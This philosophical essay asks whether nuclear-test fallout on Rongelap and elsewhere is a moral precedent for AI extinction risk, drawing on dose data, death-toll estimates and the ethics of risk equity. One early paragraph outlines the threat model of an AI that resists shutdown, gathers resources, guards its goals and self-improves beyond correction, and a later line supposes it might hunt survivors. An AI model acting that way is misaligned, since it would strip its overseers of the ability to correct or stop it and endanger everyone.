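# How far the moral precedent of nuclear test fallout applies to AI risk

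## The argument from nuclear testing to AI, and how to test it

Between 1945 and 2017, at least eight states, and probably nine, exploded nuclear weapons to test them and to impress their rivals. Many of those explosions dropped radioactive debris, known as fallout, on islanders, indigenous peoples and rural communities who had not agreed to it. Some critics of artificial intelligence (AI) treat that history as a moral precedent. They think the companies that build advanced AI are also running a dangerous experiment on people who never agreed to take part, and that this experiment puts everyone at risk because it could lead to human extinction.

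An argument of this kind depends on how alike the two cases are. One difference is who is at risk. A bomb test on an atoll endangered the people downwind but not the officials who ordered it, whereas a runaway AI, if such a thing is possible, would kill its makers along with everyone else. This difference could weaken the precedent, strengthen it, or have no effect on it.

### The tests

*Is it Safe?* (Casey-Maslen, Østern and colleagues, 2025), a study for the aid organisation Norwegian People's Aid, counts 2,069 tests involving 2,425 nuclear devices (a single test can set off several). These are estimates, since the testing states still keep part of the record secret. About a quarter of the tests, 541, were classed as atmospheric, which covers explosions on or above the ground, under water and in space. The other 1,528 were underground and generally did less harm, though some leaked radioactive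 gas or threatened groundwater.

Most nuclear test sites were in colonies, former colonies or the territories of ethnic minorities, according to *The Devastating Consequences of Nuclear Testing* (2023), a survey by ICAN and IPPNW Germany, which campaign against nuclear weapons. The United States carried out 67 tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and also tested in Nevada, on traditional Western Shoshone land. The Soviet Union set off more than 450 explosions over forty years at its largest site, Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Britain tested on Aboriginal land in Australia in the 1950s, at Maralinga and elsewhere. France carried out 17 tests in the Algerian Sahara, then 193 in French Polynesia, the last of them in 1996.

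Castle Bravo, a 15-megaton American explosion in 1954, is the clearest example of what exposure could mean. It took place about 160 kilometres from Rongelap Atoll in the Marshall Islands and produced far more fallout than scientists had predicted. Within hours, as *The legacy of nuclear testing* recounts, ash and fragments of coral fell on the islanders' homes, water and food. People suffered burns and lost their hair. The American authorities moved the islanders away some days later, but after three years encouraged them to return because they wanted to study the effects of the remaining radiation. Debris that lands within hours or days, up to some hundreds of kilometres from a test, is called local fallout. The finer debris that drifted around the world has a separate death toll.

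### The forecast of extinction

Unlike the harm from nuclear test fallout, the harm feared from AI has not happened and may never happen. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways AI might cause human extinction. People might use it to make weapons of mass destruction, such as an engineered pathogen, or an AI system might pursue its own goals that conflict with human survival.

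The second route gets more attention. The argument is roughly that it is hard to specify exactly what an AI system should aim for, so its builders may get it wrong. Almost any aim gives a system reason to stay switched on, since it cannot achieve anything once it is off, and to gather resources and keep its aim unchanged. If AI systems also become able to improve themselves, they could quickly overtake human intelligence, and by the time anyone noticed the mistake, nobody would be able to correct it.

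In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems do what their builders intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His post, reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, backed up a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon gave no percentage, but he said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of this decade. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come "in the next few years", as reported in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI*.

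In 2023, as a psychologist recalls in Down To Earth, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said that the risk of extinction from AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In that statement, they ranked the risk without estimating its probability.

Hubinger and Coxon's claim is a forecast about AI systems that nobody has built yet, not about those now on sale. Hubinger rates the risk from current models as low and worries about superintelligence, a system smarter than the smartest humans. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon told CNN there is no risk of extinction right now.

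Many researchers reject the claim that AI could destroy humanity. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has called it "very unlikely and speculative". Timnit Gebru, another prominent critic, regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, wondered whether some of the September statements were marketing, as Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Only Mitchell's objection directly addresses the probability. The other two concern motive, and a warning can be correct even if it benefits the person who gives it. Swoboda and colleagues also find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

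AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of an existential catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Field also surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, and at least a fifth of the group must have held both.

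The survey is weak evidence about how large the risk is. Only one in ten of those Field contacted replied, the questions were about catastrophe in general, and only about ten of the respondents worked on AI safety. They were by far the most worried, and Field had recruited most of them through an AI safety fellowship. The survey doesn't show whether they were worried because they knew the arguments or chose AI safety because they were already worried. It does show that people within the profession disagree about the risk.

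### What scholars take from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and sorted them by the problem they address. Some discuss the 1940s, when physicists tried to keep fission research secret and the United States proposed, in the Baruch Plan, to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Others are about rivalry between great powers and borrow ideas such as deterrence. A large group is about whether AI needs treaties or an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The most recent group is about domestic safety rules and draws on examples such as the licensing of nuclear power plants and the law on who pays after an accident.

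In Hatz's account of the 43 works, none takes the victims of nuclear testing as its precedent. Part of the reason may be how she searched. The search terms she lists include "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", but none refers to fallout or its victims, and she excluded works that make no recommendation for governing AI or reducing its risks. She could easily have missed an essay on what the United States owed the people of Rongelap. Her review is therefore good evidence that scholars of AI governance have mostly used other precedents, but only weak evidence that nobody has made the moral comparison.

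Hatz argues that scholars use nuclear history as a source of concepts, as a warning about policies that fail, and as proof that statesmen once took very ambitious proposals seriously. None of these uses requires AI and bombs to be closely alike, which is her answer to the familiar complaint that the two are too different to compare. Sometimes the differences are themselves instructive, for example if inspectors could count uranium but can't count software.

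Anyone who cites nuclear testing as a moral precedent to argue that AI development wrongs people must show that the two share whatever made testing wrong.

### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the argument looks like this:

1. Nuclear testing wronged the people it exposed to fallout.
2. It wronged them because it had certain features.
3. The development of advanced AI has the same features.
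4. Therefore the development of advanced AI wrongs the people it exposes to the risk of extinction.

Not everyone accepts the first premise. No nuclear-armed state has formally apologised for the harm its tests did, and when these states admit the harm, they usually describe it as a legitimate sacrifice for national security. The premise is also a moral claim, not a legal one. Casey-Maslen and colleagues think the moral case is beyond dispute, but they concede that many of the tests may not have violated the human rights law in force at the time. The precedent will not persuade anyone who thinks the tests were justified. The argument is an appeal to consistency, meant for people who already believe that the islanders had a just complaint.

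The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which must mean that the features were enough to make testing wrong, at least when nothing outweighed them. If testing merely happened to have these features, AI could have all of them too without wronging anyone.

So a difference between the two cases defeats the precedent only if it removes something that made nuclear testing wrong. If a state exploded its bombs near informed volunteers and no one else, that would remove a large part of what was wrong, perhaps all of it. Changing the day of the tests would remove none of it. If the state also lied to the neighbours about the dose they received, that would add a wrong and strengthen the case against it.

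An act can be wrong for several reasons at once. A man who drives drunk and too fast does wrong in two ways, and if he turns out to have been sober, he was still speeding. Similarly, AI development might lack one of the features that made nuclear testing wrong but keep others that are bad enough by themselves. Showing that one feature is missing therefore narrows the argument but doesn't necessarily defeat it.

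Many of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons described in the literature don't affect this test. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that the two are more different than alike. Among other differences, they list that AI is general-purpose, decentralised, led by private firms, often openly available and growing cheaper. These are good reasons to doubt that arms control will work on AI, but the complaint of a family on Rongelap never depended on how many organisations could build a bomb, or at what price. That AI "has not yet caused mass deaths" is the one difference on their list that does bear on the moral argument.

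Which features made testing wrong? There are five plausible candidates:

- The burden fell unfairly. In all nine countries where atmospheric tests took place, Casey-Maslen and colleagues note, the affected land includes territory that Indigenous peoples never ceded.
- The people exposed had no part in the decision, and governments seldom sought their consent.
- The victims were identifiable. Yami Lester was ten when Britain began testing near his home in the Australian outback in 1953, and within four years he was blind.
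- Compensation failed. France has awarded €90.8 million to 1,026 recognised victims, according to IPPNW (2026), an international federation of physicians opposed to nuclear weapons, and only two of the successful claims were Algerian.
- The benefits went to others, chiefly the nuclear-armed states and their allies, whose strategic interests the tests served.

The list leaves out some of what the testing states did. In Australia, for instance, officials had bones taken from dead children for radiation research without telling the parents. The argument does not depend on a parallel to this in AI, because the fallout would have wronged those families even if nobody had studied them.

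### Before and after the outcome

Whether a risk wrongs someone can depend on whether we judge it *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, or *ex post*, by how people fare in the possible outcomes. Suppose a test will kill exactly one of a hundred islanders, and nobody can tell which. *Ex ante*, every islander faces a 1% chance of death, so a hundred people each have a small complaint. In every possible outcome, though, one islander dies and ninety-nine are unharmed, so *ex post* one person has a very large complaint.

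The choice matters a great deal to contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that someone the act affects could reasonably reject. A contractualist compares individuals' objections one at a time, rather than adding up small benefits to millions of people and weighing the total against one death. That suits the argument from precedent, whose first premise is about people with a complaint, not a sum of harm. But she still has to decide whether the islander's objection is that he ran a 1% risk or that he died.

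### A record and a forecast

The two cases also differ in their evidence. Fallout can be measured, and it has already caused harm. The record has gaps, many of them created by the testing states, but researchers have used declassified papers and old weather data to reconstruct where debris fell. Extinction by AI can only be forecast, and experts' estimates of its probability span almost the whole range from zero to one.

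Judged ex ante, a complaint about a risk is stronger the more probable the harm. If Hubinger is right, every living person has a more than one-in-ten chance of dying because of AI within ten years, which is a very serious risk to impose on anybody, but if LeCun is right, there is almost nothing to complain about.

Whether the builders owed anyone a say is a separate question. The time to ask the people of Rongelap was before the explosion, when their injuries were also only a forecast, and an inaccurate one. Even if the scientists had been right about Castle Bravo and the ash had fallen on empty sea, the United States would still have risked the islanders' health without asking them.

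A defender of the AI companies could fairly reply that the forecast of harm from nuclear testing was better founded than the forecast of harm from AI. The testers knew that radiation injures people. ICAN and IPPNW Germany quote a 1957 British report on a test in what is now Kiribati, which put the dose at about fifteen times what the international radiation protection commission would permit and dismissed the danger as slight and confined to "primitive people". With AI, experts dispute whether the proposed mechanism of harm would work at all. That is a real difference, and some risks are so improbable that nobody needs to ask permission to impose them, as when airlines fly over towns without polling the residents.

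The argument from precedent therefore holds only if the chance of extinction is more than negligible, though that chance could be much lower than ten per cent. People who build these systems and believe Hubinger's figure cannot excuse themselves by citing LeCun's.

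## How local test fallout was and how global AI risk is

Test fallout was very local in terms of the dose each person received, but on the usual estimates nearly all the deaths it causes will be among people who never lived near a test site, most of them in future generations. AI has already harmed particular people in particular places, though it is natural to think of AI risk as global.

### Castle Bravo, near and far

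The Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 produced both local and global fallout. *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* (Torres, 2023) recounts that physicists expected a yield of about six megatons and got fifteen. The explosion threw some ten million tons of powdered coral into the air, and radioactive flakes settled over about 7,000 square miles of the Pacific. Traces also turned up in Japan, Australia, India, the United States and Europe. These traces were global fallout, debris that rises high into the atmosphere and comes down across the whole world over months or years.

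*Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), gives the doses in sieverts, a unit of radiation dose to the whole body. About six sieverts is enough to kill. The 67 people on Rongelap, three of them unborn, received an average of 1.9 sieverts from sources outside the body before the Americans moved them. The average was 1.1 sieverts on neighbouring Ailinginae and 0.1 on Utrik, farther east. The islanders also took in radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. Young children received the highest thyroid doses, with one-year-olds receiving more than four times the adult dose.

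The average person's dose from all countries' atmospheric tests, over all time, is 3.5 millisieverts, less than the dose from a typical CT scan. The people of Rongelap received about 540 times as much from a single explosion.

Even that ratio understates the gap. UNSCEAR's 3.5 millisieverts is the sum of average annual doses into the far future, so no one person will receive all of it. The average annual dose peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, and the people of Rongelap had already received about 17,000 times that within days. Their 1.9 sieverts also excludes the dose from fallout they swallowed or inhaled.

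The dose fell off gradually between these extremes. Makhijani (2025) points out in *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands* that even on the so-called low exposure atolls, the average thyroid dose was 60% higher than among the people evacuated from Pripyat, near Chernobyl, in 1986. U.S. government scientists' predictions of extra cancers among the Marshallese have ranged from 170 to 500. The same rate in the United States of the 1950s would have meant two to six million extra cancers.

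Global fallout was uneven too, though much less so. At its peak, the average annual dose in the northern hemisphere was about twice that in the southern. Between 40 and 50 degrees north, which includes the northern United States and most of France, doses from the long-lived materials were one and a half times the northern average. Some citizens of the testing states therefore received higher than average doses from global fallout, though far lower than those on Rongelap.

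If harm is proportional to the total dose, however, almost all the harm from fallout is worldwide. The doses to the people exposed to Bravo on the three atolls add up to 160 person-sieverts. The total for the whole world, present and future, is about 30 million person-sieverts. Even after adding UNSCEAR's totals for the people downwind of the Nevada and Semipalatinsk sites, the local share is well under 1%.

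### Sakharov's calculation

Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, accepted that "if". Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, worked out how many people a one-megaton explosion in the air would eventually harm. His calculation goes like this:

1. The explosion releases about 2.25 × 10²⁶ spare neutrons. Fission and fusion give nearly the same number per megaton, so the "clean" hydrogen bomb that some American scientists were promoting would be no safer in this respect.
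2. Nitrogen in the air absorbs the neutrons and turns into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that takes more than 5,000 years to lose half its strength. It mixes into the air, the sea and every living body.
3. Cosmic rays make carbon-14 in the same way, at a known rate, and Sakharov knew how radioactive natural carbon was as a result. Dividing the second figure by the first told him that each new atom of carbon-14 leads to about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ decays in every gram of carbon in circulation.
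4. A megaton therefore causes about 4.5 million decays per gram of carbon, spread over thousands of years. Carbon makes up about 18% of the body, and from the energy of each decay he got a dose of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgens, or roughly 0.0075 millisieverts.
5. He assumed that 30 billion people would be alive, on average, while the carbon-14 decayed.
6. He estimated that one roentgen causes a hereditary disease in one case out of 10,000. He then tripled this to allow for cancer, weakened immunity and other effects.

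Multiplying these figures gives about 6,600 victims per megaton after rounding. Radioactive strontium and caesium, which do their damage within a generation or two, raised the total to about 10,000. Sakharov believed the tests up to then had amounted to 50 megatons, so he put the toll at half a million, counting serious illnesses as well as deaths.

Sakharov's calculation assumes that there is no threshold dose below which radiation does no harm. He argued that a single ionisation (which knocks an electron out of an atom) can alter a gene, so every extra dose adds a proportionate risk. On this assumption, a thousand people who each receive one millisievert will suffer as many cancers in total as ten people who each receive a hundred. If there were a threshold even slightly above the level of global fallout, the worldwide toll would be close to zero, and test fallout would have been a local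 harm.

The evidence favours Sakharov, though it doesn't extend to the lowest doses. Casey-Maslen and colleagues report that among survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the risk of cancer rises in a straight line with dose and shows no threshold. They also cite an Australian study of 680,000 young people who had CT scans averaging 4.5 millisieverts. In the decade after one scan, they had 24% more cancer than unscanned people. Doctors may have scanned some of them because they were already ill, which could explain part of the difference. Global fallout delivered only a fraction of a millisievert a year, so applying these findings to it is an extrapolation, though a standard one.

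*The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (von Hippel, 2022) checks Sakharov's other inputs against modern figures. UNSCEAR assumes a future population of ten billion, a third of Sakharov's figure, but the American National Academies now put the risk of cancer at 5 to 20% per sievert, against his 1 to 2%. The two errors roughly cancel out. Sakharov's method gives three million victims of carbon-14 for the 440 megatons that all countries eventually exploded in the atmosphere, and the modern figures give between 1.3 and 5.2 million.

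Defenders of testing replied that people get more radiation from cosmic rays than from tests. That was true, and the tests raised the natural level of carbon-14 by only about 2%. But as Sakharov pointed out, the harm done by natural radiation doesn't cancel the additional harm done by tests.

### The estimate of two million deaths

In January 2026 Norwegian People's Aid published the study by Casey-Maslen and colleagues. Its press release, *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities*, put the likely toll of atmospheric tests at at least two million extra cancer deaths over time, and a similar number of deaths from heart attacks and strokes. AFP's *'They poisoned us'* (2026) added the two figures and reported at least four million premature deaths.

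Both halves of that total come from earlier calculations. In 1991 a commission set up by IPPNW and an American research institute multiplied UNSCEAR's worldwide dose of about 30 million person-sieverts by the National Academies' estimate of the cancer risk at the time, and got 430,000 deaths by 2000 and 2.4 million in all. A later international study, SCOPE 59, predicted 1.5 million deaths over 10,000 years, which Casey-Maslen and colleagues extend to about two million over all time.

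The deaths from heart disease and stroke are less certain. Research on nuclear workers and others suggests that radiation adds about as much to the risk of dying from circulatory disease as from cancer, so Casey-Maslen and colleagues count as many circulatory deaths as cancer deaths.

They think the true toll is higher, because recent studies find more harm from low doses than older risk estimates allowed, and because nobody has counted leaks from underground sites. But it could also be lower, because burning coal and oil adds ordinary carbon to the air, which dilutes the carbon-14, and because cancer treatment may improve a great deal. UNSCEAR expected 90% of the dose from carbon-14 to arrive after 2050, and nobody can say how many people will be alive in the year 6000 or what their doctors will be able to cure. "At least two million" is therefore reasonable as a central estimate but not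 as a minimum.

Also, no one can check this estimate by counting deaths, because a cancer caused by fallout looks like any other. As von Hippel explains, the extra cases will disappear among the far larger number that would have happened anyway. AFP reported that hundreds of thousands of people are "known" to have died already, but the press release had correctly said "estimated".

Local harm is easier to study than global harm. Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues (2007), in *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, could examine 3,709 Marshallese born before Bravo, 60% of those still alive. It is a separate moral question whether deaths matter less when nobody can trace them to a particular person.

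### From global fallout to the test ban

People in the testing states could see that they were exposed too. Laboratories found radioactive strontium in baby teeth, and protests spread around the world. According to UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016), UNSCEAR was set up in response to concern about fallout in air, water and food, and its first report provided the scientific basis for negotiating a ban.

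Protest alone did not stop the tests. After a pause in 1959 and 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union set off 264 megatons in two years, more than half of all atmospheric testing ever done. When Sakharov appealed to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader said he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people. Von Hippel credits the eventual ban to both the protests over fallout and the shock of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962.

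Negotiators had also been stuck on how many inspections of suspicious earth tremors each side would allow. Sakharov urged his government to ban tests everywhere except underground, and in 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain agreed to do so in the Partial Test Ban Treaty. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

So the three governments gave up the tests that sent debris around the world and kept the ones that mostly didn't. Disputes over inspections explain part of that bargain, but it is hard to imagine the same treaty if fallout had landed only on atolls.

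### Whether Trinity could ignite the air

One feared harm from nuclear testing was also the destruction of all life on Earth. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen, and that the reaction would spread around the planet. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that it would not, because the burning gas would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. In July 1945 the United States went ahead with Trinity, the first nuclear test, in New Mexico.

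In August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller concluded in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They added that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, which made further work "highly desirable". A common version of the story is that the test went ahead despite this request, but the report had not yet been written. The report suggests that experts still saw gaps in the argument after the United States had exploded five atomic bombs.

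The figure of three in a million often quoted with this story comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but calculations showed it was slightly less. The 1946 report contains no such probability, and Bethe rejected the figure because he thought the reaction was impossible, not merely unlikely. The figure is at best the largest risk Compton said he would accept, not a good estimate of the risk he took.

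### AI harm with a place and a date

AI can also do local harm. In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The car's software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Herzberg had not agreed to be part of the test. Her death is closer to what happened on Rongelap than extinction would be, because the danger was to people near the experiment and the victim can be identified.

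Nancy Jecker and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI and the Falling Sky* that alarm about extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing, and that fall unequally. They want these harms to get more of that attention. Their objection applies even to sincere warnings of extinction, because these take up time and money that could have gone to people who are already worse off.

Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, replied by examining longtermism, the view that people alive today have a duty to protect the very large number who may live in the future. They acknowledged the critics' fear that if future people always outweigh present ones, it could seem permissible to neglect or even harm people now to secure a long future. They proposed a "multigenerational bioethics" that would weigh the claims of present and future people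 together and draw on more than one ethical theory.

That is a sensible aim, but it leaves open how to divide a fixed budget between the two, which is Jecker and colleagues' concern. Nuclear history gives some support to both sides. Alarm about worldwide fallout helped end American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, which also protected people living near the test sites. Yet Norwegian People's Aid finds that, more than sixty years later, no international body is responsible for helping people the tests had already harmed. Global alarm clearly wasn't enough to get them help, though this doesn't prove that it crowded them out, since they might have been neglected anyway.

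The dispute matters less to the argument from precedent than it seems to. Jecker and colleagues object to where attention is going, but a company could be wronging everyone by risking extinction even if the public would do better to worry about something else. The argument also doesn't need longtermism, because Hubinger's forecast covers the next ten years and most of the people at risk are therefore already alive.

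### Three classes of risk

These cases fall into three classes. The first is local, or concentrated, risk, which falls heavily on a small group and little or not at all on most people. Examples are the local fallout from Bravo, the fallout downwind of the Nevada and Semipalatinsk test sites, and the risk from Uber's test car.

Global fallout spreads thinly over the whole world. It puts every living person at risk, but each person's chance of harm, such as cancer, is small and largely independent of everyone else's. With so many people exposed, it is practically certain that nearly everyone will escape harm and, if even the smallest dose carries some risk, that some people will die.

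In the third class, the risk is again universal, but it is also correlated, meaning that its victims are harmed together or not at all. This class includes the ignition of the atmosphere and extinction caused by AI. If there were a one-in-4,000 chance that AI would kill all eight billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths would be two million, the same as the estimate for cancers from fallout. But by far the most likely outcome would be that nobody died.

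Torres doubts that the AI companies' work belongs in the third class. After Bravo, Bertrand Russell and others warned that fallout from a nuclear war could bring "universal death", but more recent studies suggest they were mistaken. Torres argues that it is hard to kill everyone when some people live in Antarctica, Siberia and the Amazon rainforest, and that the warnings about AI may be exaggerated in the same way. This is a good reason for caution about the word "extinction". It is a weaker reply to the fear that an AI system would work against human survival, because such a system, unlike fallout, might seek out survivors. And a catastrophe that spared a few remote villages would still be much more like the third class than like global fallout.

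The size of each person's risk matters as well as how widely the risk is spread. The 1991 commission's figures imply roughly an 8% chance of fatal cancer per sievert. At that rate, the risk is at most one in 3,600 from the average worldwide dose and about 15% from the external dose on Rongelap. The Rongelap figure is rough because it applies an average rate to a very high dose and leaves out the islanders' thyroid doses. But if Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is right, everyone alive faces a risk from AI about as large as the one Bravo posed to the people of Rongelap.

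Nuclear testing exposed a few people to a large risk and everyone else to a small one, so the objection that testing, unlike AI, endangered only a few people is mistaken. No test is known to have exposed everyone to a large risk at once.

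## A burden on a few compared with a burden on everyone

Part of the islanders' complaint about Castle Bravo is that the risk fell on them and not on the officials who ordered the test. Nobody could make that complaint against a company whose AI threatened its own staff as much as everyone else. If this unfairness were the only thing wrong with testing, the case against testing would not apply to a risk spread evenly over all of humanity.

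### Why equal risks can mean larger disasters

Risk equity is the preference for equal individual chances of harm, other things being equal. Catastrophe aversion is the preference for avoiding many deaths at once, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. A government might reasonably want both, but Ralph Keeney (1980) defined them formally in *Equity and Public Risk* and proved that they conflict. In *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, he explained that he had in mind cases like a power plant, where a small group often bears the risk and a different group gets the benefits.

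Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) generalize the definitions in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. A change makes risks more equal if it shifts some chance of death from a person in greater danger to a person in less danger, without reversing which of them is in greater danger. One distribution of possible death tolls is more catastrophic than another if it has the same average but is more spread out, so that extreme tolls are more likely.

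Suppose a test endangers at most two people, an islander and an official. The islander could run the whole risk, a 0.2 chance of death, or each could run a 0.1 chance. If they share the risk, their deaths might be independent, like two cancers that develop separately, or perfectly correlated, so that either both die or neither does.

| Who runs the risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
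| Islander 0.2, official 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 each, independent | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 each, perfectly correlated | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in every row. In the second row, for example, it is 0.18 plus twice 0.01.

Keeney's result is about the step from the first row to the second. When two people's risks are independent, the chance that both die is the product of the risks. If the risks must add up to 0.2, that product grows as they become more equal, from 0.2 × 0 = 0, through 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075, to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The expected number of deaths stays the same, so the chance of no deaths must rise by as much as the chance of two. This makes the possible death tolls more spread out, which is what "more catastrophic" means.

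The same holds for any number of people, provided all their risks are independent before and after the change. Keeney concluded that anyone who judges policies by the number of deaths and also wants equal risks must be willing to gamble with that number.

When the risks are independent, though, the gamble is usually mild. If each of eight billion people had a separate one-in-4,000 chance of dying, the death toll would almost certainly be within 5,000 of two million.

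### When people die together

Real disasters seldom strike people independently. Bernard and colleagues therefore asked what happens to Keeney's conflict when risks are correlated.

If two people's individual risks stay the same, a higher correlation between those risks makes the range of outcomes more catastrophic. A correlation of 0 means that their fates are unrelated, and 1 means that they always coincide. When each person has a 0.1 chance of death, the chance that both die is 0.01 plus 0.09 times the correlation. This is 0.01 at a correlation of 0 (the second row of the table) and 0.10 at a correlation of 1 (the third row).

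The risks can also be negatively correlated. Suppose the islander and the official toss a coin to decide which of them will stand near the bomb and run the whole 0.2 risk. Before the toss, each has a 0.1 chance of dying, but they can't both die. The chances of no, one and two deaths are then 0.80, 0.20 and 0, the same as when the islander had no choice. The lottery therefore makes their prospects equal without making a disaster more likely.

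Sometimes equality makes disaster less likely. In one of Bernard and colleagues' examples, two people start with independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, which gives a one-in-eight chance that both die. A change that gives each a risk of 3/8, but ensures that they never die together, is both fairer and less catastrophic. Keeney's conflict therefore holds whenever correlation stays the same or rises, and disappears only if sharing the risk lowers the correlation by enough. When one person starts with no risk, like the official, sharing can at best leave the chance of catastrophe unchanged, as the coin toss does.

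New technology can easily have the opposite effect. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better navigation system for cars. It would make drivers' risks more equal by compensating for differences in skill, but a bug in its software might crash all the cars on the same day.

With more than two people the mathematics is harder, because the correlations between pairs of risks no longer determine the risk to the whole group. But for any set of individual risks, the range of possible tolls is still most catastrophic when the risks are as highly correlated as possible.

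Extinction matches the third row of the table, but with eight billion people. Everyone has the same chance of dying, so the risk is equal *ex ante*. Afterwards either everyone is alive or everyone is dead, so it is also equal *ex post*. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) treats these as two separate kinds of equity. For a given expected number of deaths, extinction risk is also as catastrophic as a risk can be, because the death toll is either zero or everyone, which is the widest possible range. A risk this extreme must be equal, because people who always live or die together have the same chance of dying.

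Nuclear testing mostly belongs in the other two rows, with local fallout close to the first and global fallout close to the second.

An equal chance of dying isn't quite an equal loss, because a child has more years to lose than a ninety-year-old. But that difference doesn't depend on where people live or who governs them, and it is unlike anything the people of Rongelap complained of.

### What people say they prefer

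If equality and the avoidance of disaster can conflict, it would help to know which people care about more. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked people to choose between two options for a group of 100, which Rheinberger and Treich (2016) describe in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*. In one, society would sacrifice one member of the group, whose identity nobody yet knew, and the other 99 would live. In the other, each of the 100 would run an independent one-in-100 risk of death.

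One death is expected either way. Under the second option there is a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance that one person does and a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Of the 118 people who answered, 100 approved of the sacrifice. Hammerton and colleagues took this as a sign that most people care more about avoiding catastrophe than about equity.

But the respondents may not have had to give up any equality. If chance picks the victim, each member of the group faces a one-in-100 risk under both options. The "catastrophe" was also small, since the independent risks have less than a one-in-1,000 chance of killing more than five people. And the finding did not hold up well when Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin later put the question to 53 people, 42 of whom preferred the gamble.

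Keller and Sarin also asked their subjects to imagine 100 islanders threatened by a disease, with too little serum to protect them all fully. An equal share for everyone would leave each islander with a 10% risk of death. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would cut their risk to 5% and leave the 50 southerners at 15%. Both options have ten expected deaths, and all but one of the subjects chose equal shares. Rheinberger and Treich count this as acceptance of catastrophe, because equal shares make the number of deaths slightly more variable. But the difference is tiny (a variance of 9 against 8.75), so the answers are much better evidence that people like equality than that they don't mind disasters.

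Of the 19 results Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 point towards acceptance of catastrophe, three towards aversion and three are mixed. In one of these studies, on London Underground safety, 20% of 222 people thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the opposite.

The choice most like extinction in form is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme leads to 400 deaths for certain, and the other carries a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. When the outcomes were described as deaths, 78% of respondents chose the gamble, but 72% chose the certain result when the same outcomes were described as lives saved. Because the answers changed with the wording, they aren't much evidence about which choice is right.

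These studies are even less informative about extinction. Most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and the largest toll, 200 million, would leave most of humanity alive. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used that figure, thinks losing 200 million people would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200, presumably because a society can recover from the smaller loss.

### What equality leaves out

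It is sometimes better for people to share a fate. Rheinberger and Treich quote an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four has to fly and one of the four available aircraft is defective, though nobody knows which. If they fly separately, one of them will die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, they have a three-in-four chance of all living and a one-in-four chance of all dying. Each person's risk of dying is one in four either way, and Schelling thought the family should take the same plane.

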